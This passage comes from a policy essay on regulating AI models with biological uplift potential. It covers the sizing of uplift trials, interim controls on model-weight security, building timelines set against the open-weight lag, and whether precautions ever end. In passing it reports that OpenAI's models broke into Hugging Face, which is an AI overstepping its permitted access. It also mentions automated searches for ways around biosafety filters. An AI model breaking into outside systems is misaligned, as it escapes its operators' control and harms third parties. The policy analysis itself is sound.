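people in each group. At the 6.6 per cent success rate of the 2025 trial's internet group, *n* is about 460, six times as many as that trial had. With easier tasks that 20 per cent of people can complete unaided, 130 would be enough. If the model really made success 1.4 times as likely, the larger trial would clear it only about one time in three.

A ratio has the same weakness as Gryphon's relative risks, because doubling a negligible chance leaves it negligible. So the regulator should also publish its estimate of how many people could succeed without AI.

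The quick controls could include Anthropic's two-person approval for access to the weights and its limits on how fast data can leave. Some experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed called such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. The regulator could avoid taking sides by hiring a team to test the controls by trying to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. Nevo and colleagues similarly include attempted thefts among their checks for SL4.

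The interim measure should allow exceptions. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped a broad class of research work, soon restored a restricted way of running code, and then checked whether each remaining task could resume. NIH, by contrast, refused to consider any exceptions to its 2025 suspension. But the ban on publishing the weights should have no exceptions, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

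Five qualified reviewers without a stake may be hard to find, since a few specialists have worked on both the virus and the AI disputes. Experts with a stake can testify but not vote. The reviewers also need the raw data, so they don't have to take a briefing on trust, as the NSABB did. Anthropic has promised to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support outside evaluators, including who pays them and what access they get. Officials should remember that Anthropic would be one of the companies under review.

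The NSABB published its dissenters' reasons in 2012 but not how each member ranked the options. In this example, two reviewers might write that they would drop the requirement if a larger trial put the upper end of the interval below 2. When the trial's results come out, outsiders can check whether the reviewers act as they said they would.

A deadline has little force if missing it has no consequences. Anthropic publishes targets for improving its security, and its policy calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In May 2026 the company postponed one of them, a study of isolated networks, from the middle of that month to the end of September. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of these targets, records that the company needed the resources for a wider security upgrade and that it met the new date. The explanation was useful, but the company could have postponed the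 study again.

Either of the simpler defaults would reward delay. If the whole requirement lapsed at the deadline, the developer could escape it by obstructing the trial, and if all of it continued, officials could keep it in place by doing nothing. The trial's results may also arrive on time but be inconclusive. In that case, the requirement should run for another year and then end unless the reviewers vote to renew it.

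### When protection arrives

Suppose strong security takes 18 months to build and a decisive trial takes nine. If the regulator waits for the trial and the trial finds serious uplift, the developer starts building in month 9 and finishes in month 27. If the developer starts at once, it finishes in month 18. If the trial finds no serious uplift in month 9, the developer can stop building, but it will have wasted half the budget if it spent evenly.

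The choice depends partly on how likely the trial is to clear the model. Let *q* be that probability, *W* the wasted spending and *V* the value of getting protection nine months sooner if the danger is real. Starting at once is better when

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *W*.

If the whole build costs $100 million, *W* is $50 million. Someone who puts *q* at 50 per cent should favour starting at once if nine months of protection are worth more than $50 million. Someone who trusts the first trial and puts *q* at 90 per cent should favour it only if that protection is worth more than $450 million. The regulator can narrow this disagreement by having the developer do the cheap work first. If design, permits and hiring fill the first nine months and use a fifth of the budget, the two thresholds fall to $20 million and $180 million.

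Now suppose an open-weight model matches this model's biological ability in month 12. Thieves then have little reason to steal the weights for that ability, so protection in month 18 or month 27 comes too late.

The requirement can still protect the current model's successors, so it must aim at them. Suppose the developer released the current model in month 0 and open-weight models stay 12 months behind. A model released in month 7 then keeps its lead until month 19, so security that is ready in month 18 protects it for a month. Starting at once gives at least some protection to every model released after month 6, while waiting for the trial protects only those released after month 15.

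The table changes one figure at a time. Its last column shows how long the security protects the current model before an open-weight model matches it.

| Figure changed | Ready if work starts at once | Ready if work waits for the trial | Budget wasted if the trial clears the model | Useful months: at once / waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | Month 27 | 50% | 0 / 0 |
| Trial takes 3 months | Month 18 | Month 21 | 17% | 0 / 0 |
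| Trial takes 18 months | Month 18 | Month 36 | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| Build takes 6 months | Month 6 | Month 15 | 100% | 6 / 0 |
| Build takes 36 months | Month 36 | Month 45 | 25% | 0 / 0 |
| Open-weight match in month 24 | Month 18 | Month 27 | 50% | 6 / 0 |
| Open-weight match in month 36 | Month 18 | Month 27 | 50% | 18 / 9 |

A faster trial saves money, but it cannot protect the current model if open-weight models match it in month 12. That protection depends on whether the developer can build the security before then.

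### Published estimates of the three figures

Eighteen months is plausible for a broad security upgrade. By May 2026 Anthropic had set July 2027 as the target for hardening its systems across many areas, which implies at least 14 months of work. It aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its listed improvements by then.

Protection against the most capable states could take longer. Nevo and colleagues' SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. Area Development, a trade magazine, reports that the secure rooms where contractors handle such material typically take 12 to 18 months to accredit, and that new requirements could double that time.

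Opinions on isolated networks changed within months. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology was already good enough to build SL5 sites for running finished models. RAND recommended these sites for national security and emergency response, because fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for most other work. By October, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

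Nine months is optimistic for a decisive trial. Hong and colleagues tested 153 people in eight weeks. At that pace, testing 920 people at one site would take about 11 months, plus time for analysis. The regulator would have to use several sites or set a later deadline. The models would also change during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave their participants access to two newly released models during their eight weeks of testing.

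By month 9 the developer will probably have newer models, so clearing the old one is not enough to justify stopping a build meant for its successors. The order could extend the result to any newer model that scores within a stated margin of the cleared one on quick automated tests. Anthropic's experience suggests that automated tests can be fast. When it compared an automated search for ways around its biological safeguards with a programme that paid outsiders to find them, the automated search matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. But Anthropic was testing its filters, and testing filters is easier to automate than measuring what a person can do in a laboratory.

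Twelve months is generous for the open-weight lag. *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI estimated that the general lag had been four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can train models to do well on public questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a range of 2.2 to 9.8 months for successive leading open-weight models.

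There is less evidence about biology. In August 2025, OpenAI tested the practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting skills of an open-weight model it was about to release. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Similar scores do not prove similar uplift, but people who download an open-weight model also get fewer refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions.

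All of these lags are shorter than the 14 months that Anthropic allowed for its upgrade. If they hold for biology, a 14-month upgrade that starts after a disputed finding will finish too late to protect the model that prompted it, whatever the trial shows. Quick controls could still protect that model for five months if the developer has them working after one month and an open-weight model catches up after six.

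Developers could also do much of the slow work before any disputed finding appears. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The SL5 Task Force also wants them to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise proposed developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them. The proposal includes small pilot sites that could be used in an emergency to house models whose importance became clear only after training.

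A six-month switch, started immediately, would protect the current model for six months before an open-weight model matched it in month 12. Waiting for the trial would still give it no protection before then. If open-weight models lagged by only four months, even this switch would finish too late.

### Whether the requirement would ever end

The developer has a strong objection to this plan, which is that officials may never withdraw a precaution once they impose it. The argument about uplift starts again with each new model, and an official who lifts the requirement will take the blame if something goes wrong. One alarming test could therefore burden the developer indefinitely. The history of pathogen oversight partly supports this objection.

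| Precaution | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the H5N1 papers, November 2011 | None | The NSABB reversed itself after four months |
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 | 60 days | The researchers ended it after a year |
| Funding pause at the health department, October 2014 | About nine months | Case-by-case review replaced it after 38 months |
| The same pause in other departments | About nine months | It stayed in force after 2017 because they wrote no new rules |
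| NIH's suspension of projects, July 2025 | A new policy, due that September | It had lasted about 16 months by November 2026 |

None of the precautions that ended did so because a study had shown that the research was safe. The NSABB's reversal came closest, but the failure of redaction also contributed to it. The researchers burdened by the moratorium could end it themselves. Officials controlled the pause and the 2025 suspension, which burdened scientists, and both lasted much longer than planned. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is consistent with officials having less incentive to end restrictions that burden other people.

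AI companies have ended some of their own precautions much sooner. OpenAI's 2026 training pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents involving its models, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In October Anthropic said it no longer routinely ran an extra check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

That was a sensible reason to stop, but companies can also drop a precaution because it is inconvenient. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, inferred that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its 2025 security standard because the company could not otherwise meet the standard. This is a guess about motive, although the late timing of the change is consistent with it. If officials tend to keep precautions too long and companies tend to drop them too soon, neither should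 decide alone when the requirement ends.

Annual renewal by independent reviewers would help, provided they are willing to refuse. A needless requirement lasts two years on average if reviewers renew it half the time, and ten years if they renew it nine times in ten.

The requirement could also end automatically for any model once an open-weight model has matched its biology capabilities. The EU code already has a similar exemption, under which nobody has to prove that the older model is safe. But officials should lift the requirement only after a match, not when they merely expect one. Otherwise they would repeat the problem with Gryphon's rule on published methods, under which each publication made the next look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up in this way as developers release open-weight models.

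Even with automatic expiry, the developer would have to protect each new leading model, so its costs would continue. That is reasonable if the models remain dangerous, but officials can know this only if they keep testing. The order should therefore require the regulator to keep a trial under way, and the security requirement should lapse if the trial stops. A government could then remove the protection by cutting the trial's budget. Funding the trials through a levy on developers would make that harder.
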